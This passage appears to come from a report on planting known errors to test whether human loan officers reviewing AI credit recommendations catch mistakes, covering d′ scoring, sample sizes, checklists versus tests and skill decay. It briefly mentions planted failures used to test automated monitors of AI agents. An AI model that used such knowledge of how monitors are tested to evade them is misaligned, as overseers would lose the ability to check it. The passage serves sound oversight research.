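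Other fields already use cases with known answers to check people's work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes how the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and how US clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside real patients' samples without being told the known results. Researchers have also planted failures to test the automated monitors that watch AI agents, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors at frontier AI companies.

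BCG recommends planting occasional errors and telling reviewers when they miss one. That is sensible for training, but giving the officers this feedback during the study would teach them what to look for, so the researchers should save it for the end.

Researchers also have to keep the planted errors rare, because reviewers who think errors are common have more reason to check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the researchers told an AI reviewer that checking one line of a financial statement took 3 minutes and that missing an error meant losing 10 hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600). The AI reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose. The experiment did not involve people, but loan officers may well do the same, and people who suspect a test tend to behave differently. A planted-error test will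 therefore probably overstate how much officers catch on a normal day.

The study needs three measures for each officer: the share of planted errors she corrects, the share of right recommendations she overrides, and the time she spends. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests combining the first two into d′ ("d-prime"), an index from the signal detection theory that Gaube and colleagues also use:

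d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of right answers overridden)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. A higher d′ means that the officer is better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, however cautious she is. In the invented loan cases, the officer without explanations caught 4 of 10 errors and overrode 5 of 90 right recommendations, so her d′ was about 1.3. With explanations she caught 3 and overrode 1, so her d′ rose to about 1.8. She had become better at spotting bad recommendations, but also so reluctant to overrule that she stopped fewer of them. Neither the number of errors caught nor the accuracy would show this on its own. If the bank persuaded her to overrule readily enough to catch 4 errors again, the theory predicts about 2 wrong overrides instead of the original 5.

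A comparison with no review needs no extra staff. The researchers can score the AI's recommendations as they stand and check whether the officers improved on them, using the system's real error rate instead of the planted one. In the invented loan cases, the officer without explanations lowered the number of right decisions from 90 to 89. To test whether the two controls are complements in the sense of the formula c(x,r), the researchers would also have to measure how many errors the developers fix when only they see the explanations. This is harder because a bank has many loan files but few credit models.

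### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose officers without explanations catch 40% of planted errors, and the bank wants to know whether explanations raise that share to 55%. The usual formula gives the number of planted errors that each group has to review:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.55, n is 170. The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none.

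The formula assumes that every review is independent, but a careless officer misses errors in many files. If each officer reviews ten planted errors, and her results on any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many reviews. Each group then needs 323 reviews, or 33 officers. If one file in 20 contains a planted error, each officer reviews 200 files, which takes five mornings at 40 files a morning.

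| Errors caught with explanations (40% without) | Planted errors per group, if reviews were independent | Officers per group, with ten planted errors each |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 170 | 33 |
| 50% | 385 | 73 |
| 45% | 1,529 | 291 |

A large bank could recruit 66 officers, but few firms could recruit 582. Haag's pooled experiments suggest that the average benefit of explanations is small, so the study would probably need the larger sample, which several firms would have to recruit together.

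Measuring wrong overrides takes even more officers. The 33 officers in each group would review 6,270 right recommendations, or 190 each. But with the same correlation of 0.1 between one officer's decisions, these would give only as much information as about 315 independent reviews. The study could then reliably detect a rise in wrong overrides only if the rate went from 5% to about 11%. In 1,000 recommendations of which 900 are right, that would mean 54 more wrong overrides, compared with 15 more errors caught. A study large enough to show the benefit could therefore miss a much larger harm. More files per officer would hardly help, so the researchers would need to recruit more officers or compare each officer with her own record from before the study.

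### Checklists or tests

Regulators and auditors face a simpler form of the same choice. They can check whether a firm has the required oversight arrangements, or test whether its reviewers catch errors. A checklist is cheap and treats firms alike. But Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm can afterwards defend whatever it did as the best possible option.

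A planted-error test can expose rubber-stamping that a checklist misses, but it covers only the errors researchers thought to plant. If they plant outdated debts, they don't learn whether officers notice that the system undervalues part-time income. Some harms also have no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once.

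They suggest using a checklist first, then an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. But a bank with perfect paperwork would never trigger the test, so it would be better to test a random sample of firms, including some that pass the checklist easily. Regulators could then see which checklist items are associated with reviewers catching more errors, and drop the rest. Small firms, which Langer and colleagues worry about most, could continue to use a checklist, now tested against results.

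Between tests, a firm could track measures that are easier to collect, such as how often its reviewers' overrides turn out to be right. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes this measure, along with near-miss reports and checks on whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives a reason to repeat the tests regularly. In its simulation, an organisation with a very good automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but its staff lose their skill and catch only 21.5% when the checker first fails. An organisation with a weaker checker falls only from 86.8% to 75.0%. These figures are simulated, not measured, but they suggest that a bank should sometimes test its officers without the AI's help. Very frequent small tests would be of little use, because a test with 100 errors and 100 clean cases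 measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, which is too coarse to detect the skill that staff lose from one period to the next.
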